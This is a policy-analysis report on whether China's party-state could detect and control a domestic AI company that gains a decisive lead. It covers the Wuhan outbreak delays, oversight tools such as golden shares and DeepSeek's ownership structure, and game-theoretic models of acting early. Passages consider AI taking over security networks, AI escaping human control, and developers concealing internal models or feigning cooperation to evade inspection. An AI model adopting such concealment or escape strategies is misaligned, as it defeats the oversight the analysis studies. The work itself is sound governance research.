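The Wuhan outbreak is a better test of upward reporting than the internet crackdown, because the problem grew quickly and the harm from each week of delay was measurable. Times in the table start from the first hospital report to health officials.

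| Date | Event | Days since the first report |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | A Wuhan hospital reports unusual pneumonia cases to district health officials | 0 |
| 31 December | Experts from the National Health Commission arrive in Wuhan | 4 |
| 3 January 2020 | Police reprimand Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues | 7 |
| 7 January | Xi gives instructions on the outbreak, by his own later account | 11 |
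| 14 January | The commission's head privately warns provincial officials of the worst challenge since SARS, as the Associated Press later reported | 18 |
| 20 January | The respiratory specialist Zhong Nanshan confirms on state television that the virus spreads between people | 24 |
| 23 January | Authorities lock down Wuhan | 27 |

Zhang applies her model to these weeks and attributes the failure largely to local officials who withheld the doctors' warnings to protect political and social stability. Wuhan reported no new cases for almost two weeks in January, while the city and the province held their annual political meetings.

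The dates support only part of this explanation. Central experts were in Wuhan on day 4, and Xi was giving instructions by day 11. If detection ended when the experts arrived, it took four days and the decision took another 23. But the experts did not yet know how easily the virus spread, so detection may have ended only with the private warning of 14 January, after 18 days, which leaves nine days for the decision.

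Officials imposed the Wuhan lockdown extremely fast. They announced it at about 2 a.m. and stopped public transport at 10 a.m., although they needed until mid-February to close off every housing estate.

The delay allowed the outbreak to grow. In *Early Transmission Dynamics in Wuhan* (2020), Li, Guan and colleagues estimated that cases were doubling about every 7.4 days, a rate that would increase them roughly 12-fold in 27 days. Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues later estimated, in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (2020), that acting one week sooner would have cut China's cases by 66%, and three weeks sooner by 95%.

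An AI jump could resemble the outbreak. The first signs would be ambiguous, and anyone who reported them too confidently might be punished for causing trouble. Leaders would probably hear that something unusual was happening some time before they understood how serious it was. As growth accelerated, each week of doubt would do more harm than the last.

Advances in AI would probably be harder to detect than an epidemic. After SARS in 2003, China built a national system that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to the central government, yet the response to COVID-19 in 2020 was still slow. No such system exists for models inside companies. COVID-19 patients also went to many hospitals, where doctors with nothing to gain from the virus could notice them, whereas a company's model might be known only to people who hoped to profit from it.

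Local officials may hide an outbreak because it is bad news, but they might rush to claim credit for an AI breakthrough, so Beijing could learn of it considerably sooner. But they would be reporting a triumph, and Beijing might respond with money and encouragement, as it did after DeepSeek's R1.

The greatest difference between the COVID-19 outbreak and a decisive AI lead is that a late reaction may be less effective against the lead. The party-state reacted late in January 2020, but new infections in China fell within weeks of the lockdown because quarantine still worked after the virus had spread. A late reaction might not work at all against a company whose AI had already taken over the security services' networks. The party-state kept its power after reacting late in 2020, but that is no reason to be confident that it would do so after reacting late to a decisive AI lead.

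A 27-day delay would fit easily within the three and a half months that officials had left in the earlier example of an 18.5-month window, but it would be far too long for a takeoff lasting days.

### Reasons to delay action on AI

Chinese officials have strong reasons to let a successful AI company continue operating. Zhang lists economic growth, social stability and nationalism as the leadership's main sources of legitimacy, and a world-leading AI company would support at least two of them. Local officials' careers also depend on growth.

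The "AI+" programme strengthens this pressure. The State Council launched it in August 2025 to spread AI through industry, science, consumer products and government. Its targets for adoption of smart devices and AI agents are more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials with targets like these have more to gain from increasing adoption than from raising concerns about a laboratory. If the programme succeeds, shutting down a major AI supplier would also become harder each year.

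*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes how provinces and cities compete to build up the industry. For example, the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* summarises research that credits decades of provincial, city and district support for the success of DeepSeek and five other companies in Hangzhou, its home city. In 2019 Hangzhou's province, Zhejiang, introduced "chain leaders", a system in which senior local officials work closely with the heads of industry associations to manage supply chains.

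These officials are probably better placed than anyone in Beijing to notice a change inside a company. They may know its founder, its electricity supplier and its landlord. They also stand to lose tax revenue, jobs and prestige if Beijing closes it or moves its staff elsewhere. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the state designated an affiliate of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, as a national "high-tech enterprise" in 2020 and 2023. DeepSeek's Beijing arm helped draft a national plan for data security standards in 2023, so parts of the bureaucracy knew the company long before R1.

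Local protection has limits. Zhejiang officials themselves reportedly screened DeepSeek's investors after R1. A provincial Party secretary who concealed a threat to the regime would risk far worse punishment than one who missed a growth target. Protection therefore seems most likely to cause delay while the evidence is ambiguous enough to allow a charitable explanation.

Fear of the United States also gives Beijing a reason to delay. Sheehan (2024) found that AI safety had risen among Beijing's priorities but remained closely linked to geopolitical competition. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A minister with that worry would hesitate to stop the Chinese company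 most likely to build a defence against them.

The internet crackdown gives officials another reason for caution. They know how much investment it drove away and would not want to repeat it over a false alarm.

These incentives would weaken once leaders believed that a company threatened their own power. But much of their time to react might pass before then, because the company could look like a national success during the slow first 15 months of a takeoff like Gan's.

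### How alert the leaders already are

Chinese authorities have written about losing control of AI since at least September 2024, when a framework produced under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China included the possibility that future AI might copy itself, obtain resources and compete with people for control. According to The Straits Times, the 2025 version added that a sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first. Some Chinese regulators have therefore considered a scenario very close to a takeoff.

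Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should seize the initiative in AI and win the advantage, and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In July 2026 he gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Rebecca Arcesati, a China analyst writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, says the speech contains his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She doubts that this proves concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In Chinese policy, "control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or independence from foreign technology.

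Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu, attributes the change to China's progress. While Chinese models lagged, leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and focused on regulating applications. They have become more attentive to it as Chinese companies approach the frontier.

On 16 November 2026, the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* under the byline Qing Yuan. The article warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website ran the passage again on 27 November.

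According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean, more loosely, a "burst" of intelligence.

The rest of the essay gives Chinese regulators little to act on. Qing Yuan writes about global governance and blames slow responses mainly on international negotiations, incompatible national rules and geopolitical rivalry. The remedies include sharing safety tools and using AI to shorten the time between discovering a risk and dealing with it. Qing Yuan does not propose slowing development or identify any Chinese company as a possible source of danger.

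Legislation is also still at an early stage. The State Council put an AI law on its legislative plan in 2023. In August 2026 a foreign ministry official said China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. On 3 November the NDRC promised to speed up that legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. These standards could extend to internal models, which the current registration rules leave out, if they required companies to report such models.

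Progress on a warning system has also been slow. Xi asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in April 2025 and raised the same needs again in July 2026. In November, almost 19 months after his first request, Qing Yuan was still calling for China and other countries to build such systems. Xi's attention has therefore not been enough to produce a working system quickly, which fits the bargaining account better than Zhang's.

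Leaders may also be watching for the wrong danger. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. Official warnings about loss of control are mostly about AI that humans can no longer control. A company that fully controlled its AI and used it to escape the Party's authority would pose a different danger, though monitoring advanced models could reveal either one.

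### The dispute over artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Experts disagree about whether China's leaders take the idea seriously. This matters because officials who did not expect AGI might misread the first signs of it.

Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that China's leaders take AGI seriously. The science ministry and Beijing's city government backed an institute for AGI in 2020, and the city announced measures to explore new paths towards AGI in 2023. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a related software centre in 2024, and Shanghai began its own programme in April 2025. In Johnson's view, leaders see wide deployment and frontier breakthroughs as parts of one strategy, so AI+'s focus on practical uses does not show indifference to AGI.

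Much of this evidence depends on how one translates the Chinese term for AGI, which can also mean general-purpose AI. A city might use it for any ambitious language model. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks the term has become less ambiguous. The national Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI separately from general-purpose large models. But the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not yet convinced.

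Sheehan says in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that Xi regards AI as a way to improve many industries. Americans tend to treat each new result as evidence about whether AGI is close, while China's leaders do not start from an expectation of AGI. Martin Chorzempa, an economist interviewed for the same article, thinks Chinese companies are more committed to AGI and self-improving AI than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as a goal.

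These positions are largely compatible, because Chorzempa describes companies and Sheehan describes politicians. The evidence about the companies is stronger. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The evidence about the politicians consists mostly of speeches and plans, which officials write to suit many audiences.

A leadership that believed in AGI would not necessarily restrain its developers sooner. It might demand closer supervision of them, which would shorten the time to detection. It might equally decide that China had to build AGI first, and give the leading company more chips and fewer inspections.

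How officials picture AGI may matter more than how strongly they believe in it. Many Chinese scientists expect general intelligence to come from robots that learn by acting in the physical world. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, also emphasises machines that perceive and act in their surroundings. That path would be slow and easy to see, with factories full of robots. Officials who expected it might pay too little attention to a software feedback loop.

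Chinese laboratories are already doing work that could lead to such a loop, often without calling it that. Qian cites the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, which reported in 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. It presented the work in terms of the government's AI+ targets. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Other Chinese developers regarded MiniMax as a purely commercial company with no interest in AGI, so officials who relied on companies' stated ambitions would have had little reason to visit it.

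## Evidence on control put in place before a lead appears

Officials who already hold a position in a company don't need a reason to visit it. But the party-state designed most of its preemptive controls, from Party committees to approval rules, for other purposes, such as censorship or industrial growth. How much these controls would help against an AI lead depends on whether they let the party-state detect the lead, decide how to respond or carry out its decision faster.

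### Party committees

Article 18 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), from the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, provides for Party organisations in companies and requires companies to support their activities. The Party's constitution calls for one wherever at least three Party members work. The Party's Organisation Department counted Party organisations in 73% of private firms at the end of 2017. Alibaba had Party cells by 2019, according to BusinessDay.

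In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee discusses and decides major business questions. The Party constitution gives the committee in a private firm a weaker role. That committee encourages the company to obey the law, leads the trade union and promotes Party policy among the staff, but it can't veto a training run or order the founder to hand over a model.

The committee's main advantage is that its members are employees. A Party member on the research team might notice within days that AI agents had taken over most of the work, which no outside inspector could do. But the member's report would normally go to the committee's secretary, who may be a manager with shares in the company, and then to a district or city committee that wants the company to thrive. Both have the motives to stay silent that Zhang describes among regulators. A Party committee might therefore cut the time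 to detection from months to days, or it might not help at all.

It would probably be more useful for carrying out a takeover. Officials taking over an AI developer would need people who knew its systems, and they could call directly on Party members on its staff.

### Golden shares in ByteDance and Alibaba

In April 2021, three state bodies paid 2 million yuan for 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, the main Chinese subsidiary of TikTok's owner. They were the state broadcaster, the Beijing city government's investment arm and a fund controlled by the CAC (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). According to a Financial Times article republished by the NZ Herald, the share let them nominate one of the subsidiary's three directors, and they chose Wu Shugang, who had headed the CAC's division for supervising online commentary.

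Wu has a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the distribution of profits, and votes on the top three executives and their pay. The other directors can outvote him on some issues, but not on censorship. Nobody can appoint or dismiss the editor-in-chief, the company's chief censor, without his approval. He can also chair the content safety committee or choose its chair.

The board meets at least once a quarter and whenever Wu proposes a meeting. A director who waited for the regular meetings could learn of a jump in capability up to three months late, long enough to miss the entire final surge in Gan's example. A suspicious director could call a meeting immediately, but the board's papers might not make him suspicious, since a plan to buy chips shows little about how they will be used.

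Wu's rights also apply only to the subsidiary. ByteDance said that the unit held licences for the news app Toutiao and for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and that it had no view of the group's global operations. Wu would have formal power over an internal AI model only if the subsidiary owned the model, employed its researchers or ran its computers.

The golden share in Alibaba has even less to do with AI research. In January 2023 the CAC's fund bought 1% of an Alibaba unit, Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology. People involved told the Financial Times that the aim was tighter control over content on a video site and a web browser. The purchase gave the state no stake in Alibaba Cloud, which developed the Qwen models.

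A golden share can help the state decide and act faster on anything the board controls, because an official with legal authority already sits on the board. It does little to help the state detect a lead unless the company has to disclose its internal models to the board. The CAC could demand that in a future deal, and a 1% stake would be enough, since a golden share's power comes from the company's charter, not the number of shares.

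### The officials Hangzhou assigned in 2019

In September 2019 Hangzhou announced that it would assign officials to 100 local companies, including Alibaba and the carmaker Geely. These "government affairs representatives" were supposed to improve communication and help companies carry out key projects, according to CNN Business' *China is sending government officials into companies like Alibaba and Geely* (2019). The South China Morning Post's *China assigns officials to 100 companies in nation's cradle of private enterprises* reported that the officials would not control the companies or take part in corporate matters, and described the scheme as a charm offensive during the trade war with the United States.

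The representatives could not block anything or give orders. They might have made detection slightly faster, since a regular visitor may hear about a hiring freeze or a quarrel among the founders before any ministry does. But managers chose what to tell the representatives, and would have told much less to one who passed suspicions to Beijing.

### State shareholders in AI companies

State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that one data provider tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, as Chen (2026) reports in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. But they rarely take control of AI companies. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, found that in December 2024 the state held an average stake of 6.17% in 15 companies that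 the government had named AI "national champions" between 2017 and 2019.

Even that average overstates the state's typical holding. Ten of the 15 companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, had no state equity. Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, had 41.6%, almost half the total. The figures cover only each group's parent or main operating company, so they leave out golden shares in subsidiaries. The list also predates DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

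A minority holding can still bring influence. The state-owned operator China Mobile agreed to buy 15% of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, and still held about 12% in 2021. It has representatives on iFlytek's board of directors and supervisory board, and it can nominate a member of a committee that advises on research priorities. Of the shareholdings that Cheng and Lim describe, this one is probably the most likely to reveal a change in AI research.

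At the insurer Ping An, the head of a state investment company sits on a similar committee. Ping An reported that it had adopted all of the committee members' suggestions. This could mean that the state got what it wanted, or that nobody suggested anything the company disliked.

### What the state's money bought at DeepSeek

DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, when it raised about 51 billion yuan. Some had speculated that a state chip fund would lead the round, but the founder, Liang Wenfeng, became the largest backer with about 20 billion yuan of his own money (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

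All but one of DeepSeek's outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang managed, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, citing The Information. They received no votes and could not sell for five years. The exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which invested in DeepSeek directly, received votes and avoided the lock-up. It contributed about 980 million yuan, less than 2% of the total, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. That bought about 0.28% of the company, according to 东方财富网 (2026), in *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股*.

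In the autumn, DeepSeek raised a further 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of about 615.5 billion. State investors supplied 27% of the new money, up from 2% in June, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. These investors included China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two investment banks, CICC and CITIC Securities. The national fund invested another 1 billion yuan directly. The other investors put their money into a second partnership and again received no votes, as 郑 reports.

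The table combines the registered holdings after 17 November, from 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026), with the person or body that directs each block of votes.

| Registered shareholder | Share | Who directs the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 49.70% | Almost certainly Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, for the autumn investors | 17.27% | Liang, through the managing partner |
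| Hangzhou Chengli, for the June investors | 7.04% | Liang, through the managing partner |
| National AI fund | 0.39% | The fund |

Liang owns 99% of the company that manages both investor partnerships, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*. He can therefore direct their votes while the investors keep the economic returns. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts his own economic interest, direct and indirect, at about 67.42%. At least half of that interest must come through Ningbo Cheng'en, given what the outside investors own. If he also directs that partnership's votes, he controls 99.6% of all votes.

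State investors contributed roughly 28.5 billion yuan in the autumn round, equivalent to about 4.6% of DeepSeek at the new valuation. Almost none of that stake carries votes. China Mobile's indirect interest is about 1.3%, more than three times the national fund's, but it has no vote at DeepSeek. It does have a director on iFlytek's board.

### What the national fund's votes permit

Chinese company law lets shareholders take part in major decisions and in choosing managers. In a limited company such as DeepSeek, votes are normally proportional to each shareholder's capital contribution. Changing the charter, merging or dissolving the company requires two-thirds of the votes. The national fund would need more than a third of the votes to block one of these decisions on its own, which is about 85 times its present holding.

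The fund can attend shareholders' meetings, ask questions and vote against Liang, but its votes don't let it choose a director, dismiss Liang, stop a training run or order DeepSeek to hand over a model. A separate agreement could give it a board seat or a veto, as ByteDance's charter did for the state. The reported terms mention neither, but DeepSeek had not disclosed the details of the autumn deal by 20 November, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

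State bodies invested 2 million yuan in ByteDance and gained one of three board seats. The national fund has invested about a thousand times as much in DeepSeek but apparently received far weaker rights.

The fund's direct holding gives it access to some documents. A shareholder in a limited company can see the minutes of shareholders' meetings, board resolutions and financial reports, and can ask to inspect the accounting books and vouchers, which include invoices. Law.asia's *Shareholders' right to information under new Company Law* describes a case in which a Tianjin court upheld a shareholder's request to inspect vouchers even though it was made before the new law took effect.

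A large hardware purchase would show up in DeepSeek's invoices. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about 19 million yuan in China by the autumn, according to 智东西, so DeepSeek could hardly hide thousands of these servers in its accounts. But the fund could not tell from invoices whether DeepSeek was running a better algorithm on servers it already owned. DeepSeek can also refuse an inspection that it believes has an improper purpose. The fund would then have to go to court, which could easily take longer than a three-month surge.

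The investors without votes had even less access. 杨 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* that they received little information about DeepSeek and that most who asked for better terms found no room to negotiate. At least one state investor declined to invest because of this structure. DeepSeek had more offers than it needed, so state money gave Beijing little bargaining power. Beijing has even less now that DeepSeek has the cash and most investors are locked in.

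A stock market listing could make DeepSeek more transparent. The company has reportedly hired CITIC Securities to prepare one in Shanghai. A prospectus would disclose audited accounts and research spending, and regulators could question the company before approving the listing. However, DeepSeek would first have to become a joint-stock company. Only shareholders who have held at least 3% of the shares in such a company for at least 180 days have a legal right to inspect its books, so the national fund, with 0.39%, would not qualify.

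DeepSeek's state shareholders therefore do little to shorten any of the three lags, but Beijing's power over the company never depended on owning shares. Officials in Zhejiang reportedly began screening DeepSeek's investors in 2025, before the state had invested in it. China Mobile and China Telecom also have more practical leverage as network operators than as shareholders, because they can cut connections.

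### Approval rules and the draft export controls

Approval rules make a company wait while ministries argue about what to do, whereas under ordinary supervision it could act in the meantime. Officials can also block the company by not answering. For actions the rule covers, the decision and execution lags almost disappear, provided the company obeys. The travel approvals for AI staff work this way.

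On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

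These rules would alert the ministry when a developer wanted to move a restricted model abroad, but a developer that used its best model only in Hangzhou would have nothing to register. The controls could still keep a company's models and computers within reach of the police for longer, which would give officials more time to react but wouldn't make them react faster. That would depend on the company obeying the law, since someone could carry a model out of the country on a portable drive.

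Controls on computing would act closer to the source of a jump in AI capability. China already requires an energy review before anyone builds a project that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. A three-megawatt cluster like the one that trained DeepSeek's V3 would use about 26 million kilowatt-hours if it ran all year. Officials could refuse permission for new data centres, which could slow a developer considerably, perhaps by years under the assumptions of Gan's model.

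But whoever builds the data centre applies for the energy review, and that may be a landlord or a cloud company. The application covers electricity use, not what the tenants do with the electricity. A developer improving its software on existing chips would not have to apply, and the 2023 rules on generative AI exempt internal research.

The table compares the instruments as they stand.

| Instrument | What officials can see | What they can block or order | Lag it mainly shortens |
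|---|---|---|---|
| Party committee | What members notice and report | The conduct of Party members | Execution, and detection if members report |
| ByteDance's golden share | Matters that reach the board | Appointment of the chief censor; other matters only with enough votes | Decision and execution |
| Hangzhou's representatives | What managers tell them | Nothing | Detection, slightly |
| National fund's stake in DeepSeek | Minutes, accounts and invoices | Nothing on its own | Detection of hardware purchases, slightly |
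| Draft export controls | Planned transfers abroad | Those transfers | Decision and execution, for exports only |

All five are weakest at detecting an internal model. In the earlier example, officials learned of a jump 15 months into an 18.5-month window. A golden share that let them order a halt that same day would have saved at most ten days, the time regulators needed to stop Ant's listing. An informed insider who alerted officials after 12 months would have saved three months.

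### Studies of embedded control

It is hard to measure whether Party cells and state shareholders change what companies do. Large, well-connected companies are more likely to have both, and they would probably behave differently from other companies even without them.

One measure of the Party's influence is whether companies write its role into their charters. The Party began requiring state-owned enterprises to do this in 2015. In *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021), Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt found that about 90% of listed state-owned companies had complied by 2018, while about 6% of listed private companies had made similar changes without being required to. Most private companies evidently felt little pressure to make even a symbolic gesture, though a charter is weak evidence of how a company behaves.

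Personal ties to the party-state are far more common. Cheng and Lim cite research on China's 100 largest private companies, in which only five founders or controllers had no formal ties of this kind. Such ties don't guarantee obedience. Jack Ma was a Party member when he gave the speech that led regulators to halt Ant's listing.

The evidence on state shareholdings is mostly about growth. In *The Rise of State-Connected Private Owners in China*, Chong-En Bai, Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues used registration records covering the owners of all Chinese firms. Between 2000 and 2019, private owners with direct or indirect equity ties to the state increased their share of registered capital by almost 20 percentage points. The economists estimate that this expansion may have raised the private sector's output by 4.2% a year. Companies may have good reason to accept state money, but the findings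 don't show that they become more obedient after taking it.

A field experiment gives better evidence that state investors interfere. For *Investing with the Government*, Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu asked Chinese investors and private fund managers, who together managed nearly $1 trillion, to rate profiles of potential partners. The economists varied the profiles at random and promised to use the ratings to match participants with real partners, which gave participants a reason to answer carefully.

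The average private fund manager disliked investors with government ties, and the best-performing managers disliked them most. Further surveys suggested that political interference was the main reason. Managers would have little reason to avoid state investors who never influenced decisions. These managers ran investment funds, so the result applies to AI laboratories only by analogy. DeepSeek seems to have avoided the problem by accepting state money, most of it without voting rights.

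The most useful evidence on detection comes from pollution control. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), by Michael Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues, studied what happened when Chinese cities began to monitor air pollution automatically, which made it harder for local officials to manipulate the readings. The paper used 654 before-and-after comparisons and found that reported levels of one major pollutant rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Local officials had been present all along but had under-reported the pollution.

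An official stationed at an AI company could have the same incentive to report that all was well. Automatic records of how much computing power the company's AI agents used for research might be more reliable, if the company could not alter them.

### Objections to relying on insiders

Insiders can help only if they understand what they see, and most officials lack the expertise to do so. Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows how much access specialists need. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the METR staff's reports but cannot veto them.

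METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration took 11 weeks. If Chinese officials started a similar study with three and a half months left to react, it would use 77 of their roughly 106 days. Beijing could recruit specialists from universities and state laboratories and place them in the company beforehand. They would know its normal pace and might recognise a change much sooner. Beijing might still get less candid answers than METR did, because employees would be talking to a government that could take their passports.

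Officials might also side with the company, and companies seem to expect local governments to do so. According to the Financial Times article in the NZ Herald, Tencent wanted an entity from its home city, Shenzhen, to take its golden share instead of the CAC's fund, and executives at the video company Bilibili wanted one from Shanghai.

An experiment in India suggests better incentives can reduce this problem. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their emissions. Beijing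 could similarly choose the insiders itself, rotate them between companies and send a second team to repeat some of their tests. Representatives chosen by a city that benefits from the company's success would lack that independence.

Tighter control could also slow research. Cheng and Lim argue that the state avoids controlling AI companies because it wants them to stay fast and attract private capital. Visible state ownership can also bring foreign sanctions and suspicion. ByteDance removed its name from the subsidiary with the golden share, partly to separate its global products from Wu, according to people briefed on the decision.

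Slower research has a benefit for an official worried only about timing, because it gives the party-state longer to react. But control would slow only the companies subject to it, and a less closely watched Chinese company or an American one could overtake them. Specialists who could observe the research without having to approve each step would probably cause less delay.

The prospect of control might also push founders abroad. Manus became a Singapore company in 2025, and others could follow if they expected officials to move into their offices. The travel approvals and export controls make leaving harder, and a frontier developer would also struggle to move its data centres and hundreds of researchers unnoticed. A small start-up could leave much more easily, partly because officials are less likely to be watching it.

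The same problem limits any plan to place specialists inside companies. Gul names 13 Chinese developers with their own families of models. Placing six specialists in each, the number METR has at Anthropic, would take 78 people, which is well within Beijing's means. Covering all 5,100 of the country's AI firms at the same rate would take more than 30,000. The smaller scheme would have missed Meituan, which was not among the 13.

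## Scenarios and formal models of acting early or late

A government can take control of an AI company before anything alarming has happened and bear the burden of that control every year, or it can wait and rely on seizing the company later. Political scientists have studied a similar choice, in which a country must decide whether to act against a rival before the rival grows too strong.

### Why a state that foresees a lead would act first

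Levy's *Preventive War* defines preventive war as the use of military force to forestall an adverse shift in power, on the logic of "better now than later". But fighting is destructive, so both sides would do better to agree on how to divide what they are fighting over.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why two sides may fight even though fighting is costly. The side that expects to be stronger later can promise to keep sharing, but nobody will be able to hold it to that promise once it is strong. The other side foresees this and fights while it can still win. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars, so the two sides need not be countries. They must be dividing a continuing stream of benefits, unable to commit to future divisions, and each able to use force at a cost while the balance of power between them changes.

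A Chinese AI company and the party-state would start to fit this description as the company gained a lead. Today the courts and the police can enforce a founder's promises. They could not do so once the company had a decisive lead, so the state could not rely on even a sincere promise to keep obeying just when it needed to. Leaders who foresaw the lead would therefore have reason to take control of the company beforehand, even if they trusted its founder.

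Powell's simplest case shows how large the expected shift must be. Let Δ be the fall in the state's chance of winning if it waits, and d the fraction of everything at stake that a confrontation would destroy. A state that cares enough about the future does better to act now if

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If a confrontation would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, an expected fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough to justify acting. The fall must exceed 25 points if the confrontation would destroy a fifth, and no fall is large enough if it would destroy half. For the party-state, the stakes would include its own rule, and wrecking one company would destroy only a small part of them. Leaders who saw the situation this way would have a low threshold for acting.

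The party-state might still never act if power shifted gradually. Powell revisits a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which every concession makes the other side a little stronger and leads to another demand. As long as each concession changes the balance only slightly, nobody fights, because the rising side asks for exactly as much as the other will give up to avoid a war. Fighting starts when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, would change the balance sharply. By analogy, a party-state that let one company's AI run customer services, then banks, then the power grid might never find a confrontation worthwhile at any step. It could lose its leverage this way even if it saw each change and was able to react quickly.

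If China's leaders see a fast takeoff coming, Powell's argument implies that they will act, so a failure to act in time needs an explanation. Earlier evidence makes three explanations plausible. The leaders might be surprised, since companies don't have to report internal models. They might disbelieve the warning, since Beijing seems interested in AGI but not convinced of it. Or they might be unwilling to accept what they would lose by acting, since officials have AI adoption targets to meet.

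Better inspection would reduce only the first of these problems. Leaders who read the inspectors' report but do not believe it still lose time to the decision lag. Powell's account of Britain in the 1930s illustrates how doubt causes delay. British leaders made larger and larger concessions while unsure how much Hitler wanted, and became willing to fight only as they grew more certain that they could not satisfy him.

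### Whether the company hides or cooperates

The company would make its own calculation. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in military power come from deliberate investment. The threat of preventive war deters investment that an adversary can see. If the investment may go undetected, a state may be tempted to finish it in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its adversary knows this and may attack on suspicion alone. A reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva stresses the role of delay in this model, in which new capabilities take time to pay off and the adversary can attack in the meantime.

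For AI, this suggests that a company whose research Beijing could observe would seldom try to escape state control, because officials would stop it long before it succeeded. A company that could keep its best model internal would be more tempted to try. Officials who knew this might raid a developer that had merely stopped publishing or moved chips away from serving customers.

An innocent company would want to prevent such a raid by letting the government inspect it. But Beijing also has a commitment problem, because it cannot credibly promise to leave a company alone after learning that the company has something extraordinary. After DeepSeek published its R1 model, some of its employees reportedly surrendered their passports. A founder at another company might conclude that hiding a success is safer. Rewarding disclosure with chips and contracts would weaken the incentive to hide, though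 a company close to a decisive lead might no longer need either.

A founder who planned to escape state control would also pretend to cooperate, filing every form and welcoming the Party committee, since both are easy to do. *Hedging for Better Bets*, which models rising and declining states, suggests a partial remedy. When the declining state adopts limited containment short of war, the rising state gains less by pretending to cooperate, so its cooperation becomes better evidence of its intentions. A cap on every developer's computing power might work similarly, because a company that was only pretending would gain less while it pretended.

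Such limited measures can backfire. In *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram studies "hassling", low-level action that slows a rival's growth without starting a war. The rising side does not know how well its opponent can hassle it, and therefore how fast it can grow without provoking a response. Schram finds that, under this uncertainty, a greater ability to hassle can lead to worse outcomes. Chinese technology companies have faced sudden, unpredictable crackdowns. An AI developer that expected another might rush or conceal its work, even if it would have kept within clear limits.

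### How a response standard goes out of date

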